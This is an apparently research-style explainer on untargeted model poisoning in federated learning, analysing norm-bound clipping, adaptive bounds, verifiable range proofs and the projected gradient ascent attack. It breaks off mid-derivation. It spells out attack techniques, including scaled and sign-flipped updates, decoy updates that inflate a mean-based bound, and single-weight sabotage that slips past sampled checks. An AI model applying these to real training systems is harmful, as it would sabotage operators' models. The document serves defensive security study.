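# Untargeted model poisoning in federated learning when client updates are norm-bounded

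## Federated training, poisoned updates and how damage is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. A central server holds the model, and the data owners, called clients (phones, hospitals or banks, for example), train copies of it on their own records and send back only the changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because photos and typed messages are useful for training but awkward to collect. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the bank WeBank among the systems that use federated learning.

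Because the server never sees the data, it has to trust the changes that clients send. A hostile client can poison the model by sending a change designed to ruin it. One defence that takes little computation is a norm bound, which caps the size of the change the server accepts from any one client. How much harm a poisoner can still do depends on how loose the cap is, how many clients the poisoner controls and, less obviously, how one measures harm.

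### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round, the server picks a random subset of the enrolled clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each selected client trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes, using stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the model's error (its loss) on small batches of examples. The client then subtracts the weights it received from its new weights and sends only the difference, called the client update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model, which it uses to start the next round.

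Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, define the server's step as a weighted average. In slightly simpler notation it is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(p_1\Delta_1 + p_2\Delta_2 + \dots + p_m\Delta_m)$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ is the global model at the start of the round, $w_{\text{new}}$ the model at its end, $m$ the number of selected clients and $\Delta_k$ the update from client $k$. The weight $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of all the training examples that the selected clients hold between them. A client with twice the data counts twice as much. The factor $\eta$, the server's learning rate, sets how far the model moves along the average; with $\eta = 1$ it moves the whole way.

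### Why one update can outweigh the rest

Suppose a model has only two weights, three clients have equal amounts of data, and $\eta = 1$. If the honest updates are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), their average is (2, 2). If the third client sends (−303, −303) instead, the three updates sum to (−300, −300) and the average becomes (−100, −100), even though the two honest clients still roughly agree with each other.

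Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in general. Suppose the server combines $n$ vectors $V_1,\dots,V_n$ with any fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. Then a single hostile participant can make the result equal any vector $U$ it likes, by sending

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i .$$

The proof is by substitution, because the other participants' vectors cancel and $U$ remains. With all weights equal to 1/3 and $U$ = (−100, −100), the formula gives (−303, −303), as in the example. The formula assumes that the attacker knows what everybody else sent, but this hardly matters if the attacker only wants to sabotage the model. An attacker who knew nothing and sent (−300, −300) would still have dragged the average to (−99, −99).

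The same thing happens with real networks. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) let one compromised client take part in one round. The client multiplied its update by 30 on a digit-recognition task and by 100 on a photo-recognition task, and both times that single round was enough to plant an error the attacker had chosen. Most systems still offer plain averaging. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 support averaging, and the survey lists no security guarantee for 11 of them.

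The hostile vector in the example can be recognized by its length. The ordinary length of a vector, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is about 429 for (−303, −303) and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the honest updates. A server with a norm bound $B$ can therefore clip updates, which means shrinking any update longer than $B$ until its norm equals $B$. An attacker who knows $B$ will send an update whose norm is already within the bound.

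### What attackers do, and what they want

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data and lets the client train on it as usual. The standard example is label flipping. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which an example of class $l$ out of $L$ classes gets the label $L - l - 1$, so with the ten digits, every 3 is labeled as a 6. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's software and writes the update directly. The crudest method is sign flipping, in which the attacker computes an honest update and multiplies it by a negative number so that it points in the opposite direction.

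Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning because the update need not correspond to any ordinary training, as *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Back to the Drawing Board* with the function max(x, y). Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, so bad data can never produce a gradient of −50. An attacker who writes the update by hand can enter −50 directly. However, the attacker must control the device to do this, which data poisoning does not require, so Shejwalkar and colleagues expect model poisoners to hold far fewer clients.

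Attacks also differ in their goal, independently of their method. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general. Examples include sign flipping and flipping every label on every compromised client. A targeted attack, or backdoor, aims to cause a chosen error on chosen inputs while the model otherwise works normally. Sun and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that mistakes certain green cars for birds but still recognises all other cars. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that targeted attacks may need fewer hostile clients than untargeted ones.

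Much of the older literature uses the term "Byzantine attacks", which comes from distributed computing and refers to participants that may send anything. The same survey treats these as the worst case of untargeted attack. The most important untargeted attack for norm bounds is projected gradient ascent (PGA), which trains the model to increase its loss and then rescales the update to fit the bound.

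### Counting the attacker's clients

Cross-device federated training involves thousands to billions of clients, such as phones and watches, and the server selects only a tiny fraction of them for each round. Cross-silo training involves up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. Most poisoning experiments have used the smaller scale. *SparseFed* (2021) observed that most earlier work used at most 100 devices, and only 24% of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed tested a cross-device setting.

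"The attacker controls 3% of clients" can refer to either of two shares. The population share, ρ, is the fraction of all enrolled clients that the attacker controls. The per-round share, α, is the fraction of the clients selected in one round that the attacker controls. In cross-silo training the two are equal because every client takes part in every round. In cross-device training they can differ widely. For example, if the server draws 50 clients at random and ρ is 0.1%, about 19 rounds in 20 contain no hostile client, so α is zero. Most of the remaining rounds contain exactly one, so α is 2%.

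Shejwalkar and colleagues report their results by ρ, the compromised share of all clients, while Lycklama and colleagues fix α, the compromised share of the clients selected in a round. In the latter's sustained attacks on the digit task, one of the 30 clients selected in every round is compromised, so α is 3.3%. The task has 3,383 clients. If the attacker controlled only one of them, ρ would be 0.03%, and a server that selected clients at random would pick that one about once in 113 rounds. To average one compromised client per round under random selection, the attacker would need to control about 113 clients, and ρ would also be 3.3%.

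Chen and colleagues object to fixed participation because it hides how many clients the attacker must control. They calculate that, with 100 clients and 10 selected per round, an attacker who wants at least four of the ten with 99% probability must hold 71 of the 100. Sun and colleagues compared a hostile client on a fixed schedule with random selection at a matching population share, and found that the two behaved alike, with the fixed schedule slightly more effective. A fixed α is therefore a tolerable simplification if readers interpret it as the ρ needed to sustain it, but it misleads them if they take one hostile client in the set-up to mean one hostile phone among thousands.

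### Two definitions of attack impact

To measure an untargeted attack, researchers train the model twice, once with the attack and once without. Attack impact is the accuracy without the attack minus the accuracy with it, in percentage points. Because accuracy varies from round to round, researchers must choose which rounds to compare, and the two main studies of norm bounds differ in this choice.

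Shejwalkar and colleagues take the best accuracy that each run reaches at any point:

$$I_{\text{best}} = \max_t A_t - \max_t A^{*}_t$$

where $A_t$ is the accuracy in round $t$ of the clean run and $A^{*}_t$ that of the attacked run. Lycklama and colleagues let the attack go on for 500 rounds and compare the averages over the last 20:

$$I_{\text{last}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=481}^{500} A_t - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=481}^{500} A^{*}_t$$

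If a clean run climbs to 85% and stays there, while an attacked run reaches 84% by round 200, then decays to 40% and never recovers, the attack's impact is 1 point by best accuracy and 45 points by final accuracy. Either measure can be right, depending on whether the operator tests the model after every round and keeps the best copy or deploys the final one. But best accuracy misses a late collapse, and it works worst when training starts from a good model. Lycklama and colleagues started from pre-trained models with 88% accuracy on digits and 80% on photos. Had they used best accuracy, the measured impact of an attack that wrecked the digit model from the first rounds on might have been only the gap between 88% and the clean run's peak.

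The last-20 version also misses some kinds of damage. It gives the same result for a model that alternates between 84% and 60% accuracy in the closing rounds as for one that stays at 72%, because both average 72%. It also misses a decline that would begin in round 600 and one that the model recovered from before round 480. If an attack keeps the model useless for 400 rounds and the model then recovers fully, both the last-20 and best-accuracy versions give zero damage, although the operator has wasted 400 rounds.

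Chen and colleagues criticise single-figure accuracy drops for similar reasons. They propose measuring the gap between the two runs in each round over the last tenth of training and reporting its mean and spread, which would at least distinguish the steady model from the swinging one. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) uses the same name for another variant, which divides the drop by the best clean accuracy, so a loss of 5 points counts as 5.9% if the clean model reached 85% and as 10% if it reached 50%. Comparing figures from different papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

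All of these variants also depend on a single overall accuracy figure, and Khan and colleagues point out that little can be learned from it about individual clients or classes. A model that classifies 62 equally common handwritten characters can get every example of one character wrong and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy. Of the 50 papers in their survey, 4% reported results per client.

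### Would anyone notice?

Sun and colleagues set untargeted attacks aside in 2019 because they considered them easier to detect. Such attacks lower performance on the main task, whereas with a backdoor the defender usually does not know the attacker's goal in advance. Lycklama and colleagues reason similarly that an untargeted attack prevents or slows learning, so the server can see that accuracy is not improving and eventually detects the attack.

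Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree. Their example is FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters on which federated training reaches 85% accuracy without an attack. Suppose an attack keeps accuracy between 78% and 82%. The operator would have to know that 85% was attainable to notice the loss, and real applications often lack a reliable benchmark. The operator would therefore conclude that about 80% is the best the method can do. The researchers argue that a competitor might pay for such an attack, since a small loss in accuracy can affect most users and every class of input.

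Their own experiments support their point, perhaps unintentionally. The 85% figure comes from another group's work. Their own FEMNIST training reached 82.4% with no attacker present, barely above the range that is supposed to indicate an attack. Nobody could tell sabotage from a different choice of settings by accuracy alone.

Sun and Lycklama are surely right about attacks that stall training outright. The argument that an attack can go unnoticed applies to losses of a few points, and it is strongest for a first deployment, because an operator who is retraining a model that scored 85% last year has a benchmark. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, and Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed attacks that lower accuracy by a preset amount, 10% in Pan's example, to avoid attracting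 attention.

Researchers have not settled whether targeted or untargeted attacks are more dangerous. *XFED* (2026) ranks untargeted attacks as more severe because they can cripple a model entirely, and Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker because they affect only some inputs. Lycklama and colleagues, however, regard targeted attacks as a severe threat to the model's integrity and devote most of their analysis to them.

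The dispute affects how to read the word "negligible" in this literature. Lycklama and colleagues apply it to any untargeted impact below 6 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues warn about losses of 3 to 7 points, most of which would count as negligible by that definition. But Shejwalkar and colleagues also depart from their own standard when they describe losses of about 2 and 5 points for plain averaging on FEMNIST as very low.

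## How a norm bound limits what one client can do

Enforcing a norm bound takes little computation because the server needs only the length of each client's update. The server does not compare clients with one another or check whether an update points in a sensible direction.

### Clipping and rejecting

When a client update $\Delta$ arrives, a server that clips replaces it with

$$\operatorname{clip}(\Delta)=\frac{\Delta}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2/B\right)}$$

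where $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ is the update's L2 norm and $B$ the norm bound. If the norm is at most $B$, the denominator is 1 and the update stays as it was. If the norm is five times $B$, the server divides every entry by five, which brings the length to exactly $B$ and leaves the direction unchanged.

With $B = 4$ in the earlier two-weight example, the server divides the hostile update (−303, −303) by about 107 and gets (−2.83, −2.83). The average with the honest updates (1, 2) and (2, 1) is then about (0.06, 0.06) instead of (−100, −100). The attacker can no longer move the model far, but still cancels nearly all the progress of the two honest clients because clipping does not change the hostile update's direction.

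A cruder rule is to ignore every update longer than $B$. Sun and colleagues argue that the two rules are equivalent against an attacker who knows $B$ and sends an update that already fits, because both let that update through untouched. (Their printed formula adds up the clipped updates without dividing by the number of clients. The calculations below use the average, as their training rule does.)

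Clipping and rejecting are equivalent only for the attacker. If an honest client's update exceeds the bound by 10%, a server that clips shortens it by about a tenth, while a server that rejects discards it entirely. Lycklama and colleagues avoid this difference by assuming that honest clients also know the bound and clip their own updates before sending them.

The equivalence between clipping and rejection also fails if the attacker does not know $B$. Under clipping, the attacker can send a very long update and the server will scale it down to length $B$. Under rejection, an attacker who guesses too high contributes nothing that round. *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) rejects long updates and keeps the bound secret. It also hides which updates passed, because an attacker who could see this might find the bound by trial and error. But secrecy probably gives little protection.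 A useful bound has to let most honest updates through, so an attacker can train honestly on a compromised client's data, measure the length of the resulting update and stay near it.

### How far one round can go wrong

Suppose the server clips all updates to $B$ and averages them with equal weights, and the attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the clients selected in the round. Let $h$ be the average of the honest updates after clipping and $x$ the average of the hostile ones. The server's average is

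$$a=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,x .$$

Subtracting $h$ gives the distance by which the attacker has moved the result:

$$\lVert a-h\rVert_2=\alpha\,\lVert x-h\rVert_2\le\alpha\left(\lVert x\rVert_2+\lVert h\rVert_2\right)\le 2\alpha B .$$

The first inequality is the triangle inequality. The second holds because an average of vectors no longer than $B$ cannot be longer than $B$. With one attacker among 30 clients and $B$ = 1, the limit is 2/30, or about 0.067. Without a bound, the same client could set the average to any value.

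The attacker reaches the full $2\alpha B$ only if all honest updates are identical and of length $B$, and the hostile ones point in the opposite direction. Real clients have different data, so their updates partly cancel and $h$ is shorter than $B$. If $h$ has length 0.3 in the example, the attacker can move the average by at most 1.3/30, or about 0.043.

That is about a seventh of the honest step, so training would still move forward. One attacker in 30 could reverse the step only if $(1-\alpha)\lVert h\rVert_2$ were smaller than $\alpha B$, which here means an honest average shorter than 1/29, or about 0.034. This is unlikely early in training, when the honest clients' updates largely point in similar directions. Reversing the step is easier near the end, because the honest average may be close to zero while a fixed $B$ does not shrink.

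The norm bound limits how far one client can shift the average update, which the server multiplies by its learning rate $\eta$ before adding it to the model. Lycklama and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.4 on their photo-recognition task. With a bound of 5, one hostile client among 40 can shift the average by up to 0.25 and the model by up to 0.1 in each round.

The limit also depends on how the server weights clients. If it weights them by the number of training examples they report, as standard federated averaging does, $\alpha$ has to be the attacker's share of the total weight. A client that falsely reports ten times as much data as each of the other 29 gets a weight of 10/39, and with $B$ = 1 the limit rises from 0.067 to 0.51. A server that relies on a norm bound therefore has to ignore or cap the reported example counts. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) weight all clients equally in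 *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, although they do it to have one less setting to tune.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as the distance between the server's result and the mean of the honest vectors. This definition uses the honest updates before clipping, whereas the $2\alpha B$ limit uses them after clipping. If the bound is tight enough that clipping also shortens honest updates, the total bias can exceed $2\alpha B$, and part of it would exist even without an attacker.

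They also warn that a small bias does not rule out a successful attack, because an attacker might achieve a malicious goal without moving any single step very far. This warning applies to $2\alpha B$ because it is a distance in the space of weights and does not directly measure accuracy. A shift of 0.067 could do a lot of harm in a sensitive direction but does none in a direction the model hardly depends on. The limit also covers only one round. An attacker present in all of 500 rounds could in principle add up 500 such shifts, for a total of 33, although honest clients start each round from the displaced model and normally pull it back.

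### Capping every weight separately

A server can also cap each entry of the update by itself. The L-infinity norm of a vector is the largest absolute value of any entry, and an L-infinity bound $b$ requires every entry to lie between $-b$ and $b$. To clip, the server treats each entry $\Delta_j$ on its own:

$$\Delta_j\ \longrightarrow\ \max\left(-b,\ \min(b,\ \Delta_j)\right).$$

With two weights, the updates that satisfy an L2 bound fill a disc of radius $B$, and those that satisfy an L-infinity bound fill a square with sides of length $2b$. With more weights, the disc becomes a ball and the square a cube. Enforcing an L2 bound of 1 shortens the update (3, 0.5) to about (0.99, 0.16) without changing its direction, but enforcing an L-infinity bound of 1 turns it into (1, 0.5), which points in a different direction.

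The corners of the cube are far from its centre. An update with all $d$ entries at the cap has an L2 norm of

$$\sqrt{b^2+b^2+\dots+b^2}=b\sqrt{d}.$$

Lycklama and colleagues print this limit as $d\,b^2$, which is the square of the norm. Their digit model has 44,426 weights, so an L-infinity bound of 0.01 allows an L2 norm of up to 2.1 (0.01 times the square root of 44,426, which is about 211). They found this bound tight enough to stop one kind of backdoor on the digit task. For photos, the corresponding bound is 0.05 and the model has about 273,000 weights, so an update can have an L2 norm of up to 26.

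Conversely, an L2 bound of 1 lets the attacker change a single weight by 1 if it leaves the others unchanged, a hundred times what the L-infinity bound of 0.01 permits. Which constraint is stricter depends on whether the attack gains more from many small changes or from a few large ones. The argument behind $2\alpha B$ also applies to individual weights, so under an L-infinity bound $b$, no weight in the average can move by more than $2\alpha b$, or 0.00067 for one attacker in 30 with $b$ = 0.01. But if all 44,426 weights move that far, the average shifts by 0.14 in L2 norm, twice the limit for an L2 bound of 1.

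Honest updates can also fall outside the cube. In one round on the digit task, Lycklama and colleagues found that 0.87% of an honest update's entries exceeded the bound of 0.01, compared with 81.8% for a hostile client that had scaled up its update. Clipping therefore changes few honest entries, but they are the largest ones. L2 bounds are more common in this literature because they let a client change some weights a lot and others very little, as ordinary training does.

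### Why no fixed number suits every model

The simplest policy is to choose $B$ once and keep it. But a fixed $B$ is hard to choose well, because the length of an honest update depends on the size and type of the model, the clients' learning rate, the number of training steps and the amount of data on each device. Andrew and colleagues measured update norms on six standard tasks, then compared clipping to a moving estimate of the median norm with clipping to the best of five fixed bounds. Their purpose was privacy rather than defence, so they also added random noise to the averages to hide any one person's contribution. They added as much noise as each model could take without losing more than 5% of its performance.

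| Task in Andrew and colleagues | Range of honest norms over training | Score, clipping to the median | Score, best fixed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos in 100 classes | 0.75 to 2.2 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Handwritten characters | 0.28 to 0.85 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Reconstructing images of characters (lower is better) | 0.22 to 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 0.25 to 3.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
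| Next word in Stack Overflow posts | 0.30 to 1.6 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Tags for Stack Overflow posts | 16 to 135 | 51.5 | 56.1 |

The ranges run from the lowest 10th percentile to the highest 90th percentile during training. A bound of 1 would leave nearly every update on handwritten characters unchanged but cut nearly every update on the tagging task to less than a sixteenth of its length.

The appropriate norm bound can differ even between experiments on the same data. Sun et al. and Lycklama et al. both trained digit classifiers on the same handwriting data. In Sun's experiments, 90% of honest norms were below 2 in most rounds, and a bound of 3 stopped a backdoor with almost no effect on the main task. In Lycklama's, the typical honest norm was well below 1. The two groups used different networks, and Sun's clients had a learning rate ten times as high. A published bound such as 3 is therefore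 of little use without the norms of the honest updates.

The norms of honest updates also usually shrink during training, because each update is the sum of many small gradient steps and the gradients get smaller as the model fits the data. If the bound is fixed, the attacker can still send updates as large as before, so the attacker's relative influence grows. The honest norms seldom fall to zero, presumably because clients with different data keep pulling the model in different directions.

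### Bounds that follow the clients

The server can keep the bound in line with the size of the updates by resetting it every round to a multiple $r$ of that round's median update norm. Lycklama and colleagues recommend the median over the mean because a single client can distort the mean by reporting a false norm. If 29 clients have norm 1 and the thirtieth reports 1,000, the mean rises to about 34 while the median stays at 1.

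A minority of clients that lie about their norms can move the median only within the range of the honest norms, while a majority can set it to any value. If a share $\alpha$ of the clients, less than half, report enormous norms, a fraction $0.5/(1-\alpha)$ of the honest norms fall below the median. With 10% liars, the median is therefore at the 56th percentile of the honest norms, and with 40% it is at the 83rd. Liars can also report tiny norms, which tightens the bound and slows honest training. With 40% liars, the median then drops to the 17th percentile.

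Jiang and colleagues nevertheless set the bound in their system to the mean of all clients' norms, and leave a better choice to other research. Because their servers reject any update at or above the mean, a lone attacker gains nothing by sending a huge one, but two attackers can cooperate. Suppose there are 30 clients and honest updates have norms of about 1. The first attacker sends a decoy update of norm 1,000, which the servers reject but which raises the mean to about 35. The second attacker can then get an update of nearly that norm accepted, provided the system's separate cap on single entries lets the decoy count toward the mean. Even without an attack, the servers would reject every honest update above the mean, since a bound based on the mean or the median alone leaves no room above the typical update.

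This is why Lycklama and colleagues insist on a multiplier greater than 1. They write that with $r$ = 1, the server would discard half of the updates and training would slow drastically. That is true if the server rejects updates over the bound, but clipping only shortens them. The table shows that this can be harmless. Andrew and colleagues clipped to the median itself and matched the best fixed bound on five tasks out of six. On the tagging task, the best fixed bound was 16, the tightest they tried and well below the median. Without added noise, clipping improved on unclipped training in three of the six tasks.

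There is a practical difficulty with the timing, because the server needs to know the median before the clients clip to it. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median of one round as the threshold for the next. Andrew and colleagues avoid collecting the norms at all. Each client sends a single bit that tells the server whether its update was within the current bound $C$, and the server adjusts the bound by

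$$C\ \longleftarrow\ C\cdot\exp\left(-0.2\,(\bar b-0.5)\right)$$

where $\bar b$ is the fraction of clients that were within it. If more than half were within, the bound falls, and if fewer than half were, it rises. It settles at the median. A client that lies about its bit can shift the resting point only as far as it could shift an ordinary median, and even if every client claimed to be over the bound, $C$ would grow by no more than about 10.5% in a round. Andrew and colleagues designed the rule to protect privacy, but the slow adjustment would also help against sudden manipulation.

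Google has used adaptive clipping on its Gboard keyboard, with mixed results. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a British English model for which the estimated median stabilized during training, and the engineers could then fix the bound at 5. With adaptive clipping, the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds of training. The noise that Google adds for privacy grows with the bound, and too much noise at the start can keep the model from learning, so a server that clips without adding noise might not have this problem.

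All adaptive bounds have the weakness that they rise when honest norms rise. If an untargeted attack degrades the model, honest clients have more to correct, so their updates grow and the bound loosens for the attacker too. The attacker gains no relative advantage, because the honest updates have grown by the same factor, but the absolute limit of $2\alpha B$ per round is no longer constant.

### What a tight bound costs honest clients

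Lycklama and colleagues chose $r$ = 1.5 for their experiments, which stopped backdoors aimed at common kinds of input without slowing the main task. The L2 bound then ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on Federated-MNIST, the digit task, and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10, the photo task. Dividing by 1.5 gives median norms of 0.16 to 0.57 on digits and 1.3 to 1.9 on photos. A bound fixed at 0.86 on digits would have been more than three times too high in the rounds when the median was lowest. On photos, a fixed bound would have worked almost as well as a moving one.

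Fixed bounds that were too tight, 0.1 on digits and 1.0 on photos, also slowed honest training. A bound of 0.1 shrinks the median update on digits to between 17% and 63% of its length, depending on the round, and a bound of 1.0 shrinks the median update on photos to between 53% and 77%. Even a moderate cut can therefore delay convergence.

This seems to conflict with the results of Andrew and colleagues, who clipped half of all updates in every round, usually without hurting performance. The server's learning rate probably explains the difference. Andrew and colleagues searched for a new learning rate whenever they clipped, trying values up to ten times the original, so that the server could make up for shorter updates by taking a larger step along their average. Lycklama and colleagues list a single server learning rate for each task, so retuning might have removed part of the slowdown they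 saw.

Retuning the learning rate also magnifies the attack, however. If the server halves $B$ and doubles $\eta$, the maximum effect a hostile client can have on the model, $2\alpha B\eta$, stays the same. Tightening the bound helps only while it shortens hostile updates more than honest ones. Once $B$ is below every honest norm, all updates have the same length after clipping, and a hostile client has the same influence as an honest one. Lowering $B$ further and raising $\eta$ to compensate then changes nothing. No norm bound can do better than giving them equal influence, and the attacker still chooses the direction of its update.

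Clipping also affects honest clients unequally. Andrew and colleagues point out that too low a bound discards the information in an update's length. A client with more data usually takes more training steps in a round and produces a longer update, so a tight bound tends to reduce the influence of the clients with the most data.

### Enforcing a bound on updates the server cannot see

So far we have assumed that the server can measure every update. Many federated systems deliberately prevent this, because an update can reveal the client's training data. In secure aggregation, each client adds random numbers to its update, and these cancel out when the server adds up all the updates, so the server learns only the sum. It then cannot compute any client's norm, and a hostile client will not clip its own update voluntarily. When Sun and colleagues proposed clipping in 2019, they named as an open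 problem how clients could efficiently prove the size of their updates.

RoFL, a system built by Lycklama and colleagues, solves this problem with zero-knowledge range proofs, which let the server verify that a hidden number lies within a given range without learning the number. Each client first commits to every entry of its update by sending a disguised version that it cannot change later. For an L-infinity bound, the client then proves that each entry is in range. For an L2 bound, it also proves that the squares of the entries add up to less than $B^2$. The L2 bound still requires the range proofs for single entries because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around to zero after a maximum value, so one enormous entry could make the sum of squares appear small. With 262,000 weights, the L2 proof took 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 on a weak one, and each client had to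 upload 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of the plain update.

Jiang and colleagues avoid most of this computing time by using two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server, and the servers jointly check the L2 norm without recombining them. Clients submit each entry as a fixed number of bits, which automatically enforces an L-infinity bound and prevents the odometer trick. With four clients and 62,000 weights, their system took 0.58 seconds if no server colludes with a client and 7.8 seconds if one might, compared with 1,848 seconds for RoFL. But it sent more data, 200 megabytes in the first case and 8.2 gigabytes in the second, compared with 68 megabytes for RoFL. They measured only speed and traffic, and rely on Lycklama and colleagues for evidence that norm bounds stop poisoning.

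Using two servers protects privacy only if they do not collude, and organisations have struggled to find a second operator that everyone trusts. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) therefore returns to a single server. Its protocol needs three rounds of messages and guarantees that hostile clients can affect the sum only by choosing inputs within the permitted L2 and L-infinity norms, which is the attacker the $2\alpha B$ limit assumes. Two newer designs change what the client has to prove. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the client makes separate commitments to the update's original norm and to the update scaled to length 1. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) replaces the separate range proofs for each entry with a single combined response.

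The checks are of little use unless they are exact. *PINE* (2023) describes an exact L2 check for updates split between servers, and notes that an earlier approximate protocol might accept vectors 50 times longer than the bound. For one attacker among 30 clients with $B$ = 1, that would raise the possible shift from 0.067 to 1.7.

### Checking only some of the weights

Lycklama and colleagues found a more efficient way to enforce an L-infinity bound. After the clients commit to their updates, the server picks some of the weights at random and asks for range proofs only on those. A cheating client cannot know in advance which weights the server will pick, and one failed proof exposes it.

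Suppose that the model has $d$ weights, that $v$ of them are over the bound in the hostile update, and that the server checks $k$. The server misses the violation only if all $k$ checks fall on the other $d-v$ weights, which has the probability

$$P(\text{miss})=\binom{d-v}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}\approx\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)^{v}.$$

The approximation assumes that each weight over the bound escapes the check independently, with probability $1-k/d$. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack needs at least 0.5% of the weights to exceed the bound, and they want to miss at most one such attack in 100 million. For the digit model with 44,426 weights, 0.5% is about 222. Setting $(1-k/d)^{222}$ equal to $10^{-8}$ gives $k/d\approx 0.08$, so the server has to check about 8% of the weights, or roughly 3,500.

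The number of weights the server needs to check hardly grows with the model. With 273,000 weights, 0.5% is 1,365 offending weights, and the server again needs to check only around 3,600, or about 1.3% of the total. The method therefore saves most on large models. For 262,000 weights, it cut the time a strong client needs for its proofs from 154 seconds to 9. This saving is not available for L2 bounds, because a single unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around and hide an update of any size.

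The 0.5% assumption is critical, and Lycklama and colleagues based it on tests of backdoor attacks. In these tests, the attacker exceeded the bound only in the largest entries of the update and clipped the rest. On photos, the backdoor always succeeded when 10% of the entries were over the bound, succeeded less than half the time at 5%, and never succeeded at 2% or below. On digits, the attacker also needed more than 2%. These attacks therefore needed at least four times the assumed 0.5%.

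They report no such calibration for untargeted attacks, where the assumption looks less safe. They concede that an attack might change only a few weights, or even one, but think it would have to be extremely sophisticated. That is plausible for a backdoor, which has to leave the rest of the model working, but sabotage is easier. The last layer of a classifier usually contains one number per class that it adds to that class's score, and an attacker who makes one of these numbers enormous can get the model to choose the same class for every input. Checking 8% of the weights misses a violation in a single weight 92% of the time.

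The server could catch the crudest version of this attack with no added overhead, because it sees the sum of all updates in the clear. If every client respects the bound, no entry of the average can exceed $b$, so a larger value means that some client violated it. But an attacker among 30 clients could still send up to about 30 times $b$ in a few chosen weights without pushing the average over $b$. Even if the server detects a violation, it cannot tell from the sum which client caused it.

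## Projected gradient ascent, step by step

A norm bound limits the size of an update but not its direction. Projected gradient ascent (PGA) finds a harmful direction by training the model to increase its loss instead of reducing it. Shejwalkar and colleagues introduced the attack, and Lycklama and colleagues used it as the state of the art in their untargeted tests. The results of the two main studies of norm bounds therefore depend on how strong PGA is.

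### The published algorithm

The attacker needs the current global model and some ordinary data from the compromised clients. By training honestly on that data, the attacker also obtains a few honest updates for comparison. PGA requires no access to other clients' data or updates, but it assumes that the attacker knows how the server combines updates. The attack has four steps:

1. Set a target length τ. Against a norm bound, τ is simply $B$. Against other defences, it is the average norm of the attacker's own honest updates.
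2. Start from the global model $w$ and train a copy $w'$ on batches of ordinary data, adding the gradient of the loss $L$ at each step where honest training would subtract it: $w' \leftarrow w' + \lambda\nabla L(w')$, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate.
3. Subtract the global model to get the hostile update, $x = w' - w$.
4. Rescale $x$ to length τ, multiply it by a series of trial factors from 1 upward, and send the version that moves the server's result furthest.

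"Furthest" has an exact meaning here. Let $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_q$ be the honest updates the attacker has, and suppose the server has selected $m$ compromised clients, which all send the same $x$. The objective is

$$\max_{x}\ \bigl\lVert \operatorname{avg}(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_q)-\operatorname{agg}(\underbrace{x,\dots,x}_{m},\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_q)\bigr\rVert_2$$

where avg is the plain average and agg is whatever rule the server uses. The attacker wants the greatest distance between the honest result and the poisoned one.

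The trial factors matter against rules that discard suspicious updates. Multi-Krum, for example, averages only updates that lie close to others. It discards a hostile vector that is too long and accepts a very short one that has almost no effect, so the attacker looks for a length in between. Against plain averaging, the attacker needs no search and multiplies $x$ by a huge constant such as $10^{20}$. The printed listing never updates the best distance found so far, so taken literally it would always return the last factor tried.

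PGA takes all its gradient ascent steps without a constraint and rescales the result once, at the end. Its name is slightly misleading, because projected gradient methods normally bring the weights back inside the permitted region after every step, as Lycklama and colleagues do in one of their targeted attacks.

### Why the best length is exactly B

A norm bound also makes the search unnecessary. Let $u$ be the direction of $x$, as a vector of length 1, let $h$ be the average of the honest updates, and let α be the attacker's share of the round. An update $\gamma u$ with $\gamma\le B$ passes the server unchanged and moves the average by $\alpha\lVert\gamma u-h\rVert_2$. Squaring the second factor gives

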